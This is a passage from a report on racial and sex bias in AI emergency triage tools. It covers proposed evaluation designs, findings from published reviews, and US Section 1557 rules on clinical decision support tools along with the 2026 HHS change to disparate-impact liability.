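A stronger test would introduce the tool at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates and compare hit and false-alarm rates by race and sex. The standard for judging hits and false alarms should depend as little as possible on clinicians' decisions. The test should also record how often nurses override the tool's recommendations for each group. If nurses move White patients up a level more often than similar Black patients, the gap in who gets the benefit of the doubt could return even if the recommendations are fair.

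The wider research adds little evidence on equity. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. In four studies of adults in emergency departments, AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration with a pooled AUC of 0.874. The researchers' scenarios suggest 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They describe their equity findings as projections that depend on assumptions, not observed results. They call for calibration checks in each group before hospitals use such tools routinely.

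*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews four studies of tools in real use, all of which relied on rules or decision trees. None of the studies compared accuracy between social or demographic groups, although the researchers had the data to do so.

### The legal duty on US providers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that bars providers from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools," as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*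 says the definition includes triage flowcharts, so the rule would seem to cover the ESI as well as AI software.

Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not ban such inputs, so a developer could still keep race to compensate for incomplete histories. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not on the labels they were trained on. A race-blind model trained on biased scores would therefore be covered only if it used another of the listed traits, such as age or sex, as most triage models do.

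In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity but left in place § 92.210, the provision on decision support tools. The Federal Register (2026) notice of that decision, published in June, does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

A later change makes its effect on racial bias less certain. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. KFF's *HHS’s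 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses how the change could affect racial disparities in health.

The July rule changed the Title VI regulations but not the text of § 92.210. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS might now require evidence of intent before finding that a hospital's tool discriminates by race. Intent would be hard to show for a triage model that had learned a gap from old records, since the hospital may not have known about the gap. The duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools and reduce their risks does not, as written, depend on intent.
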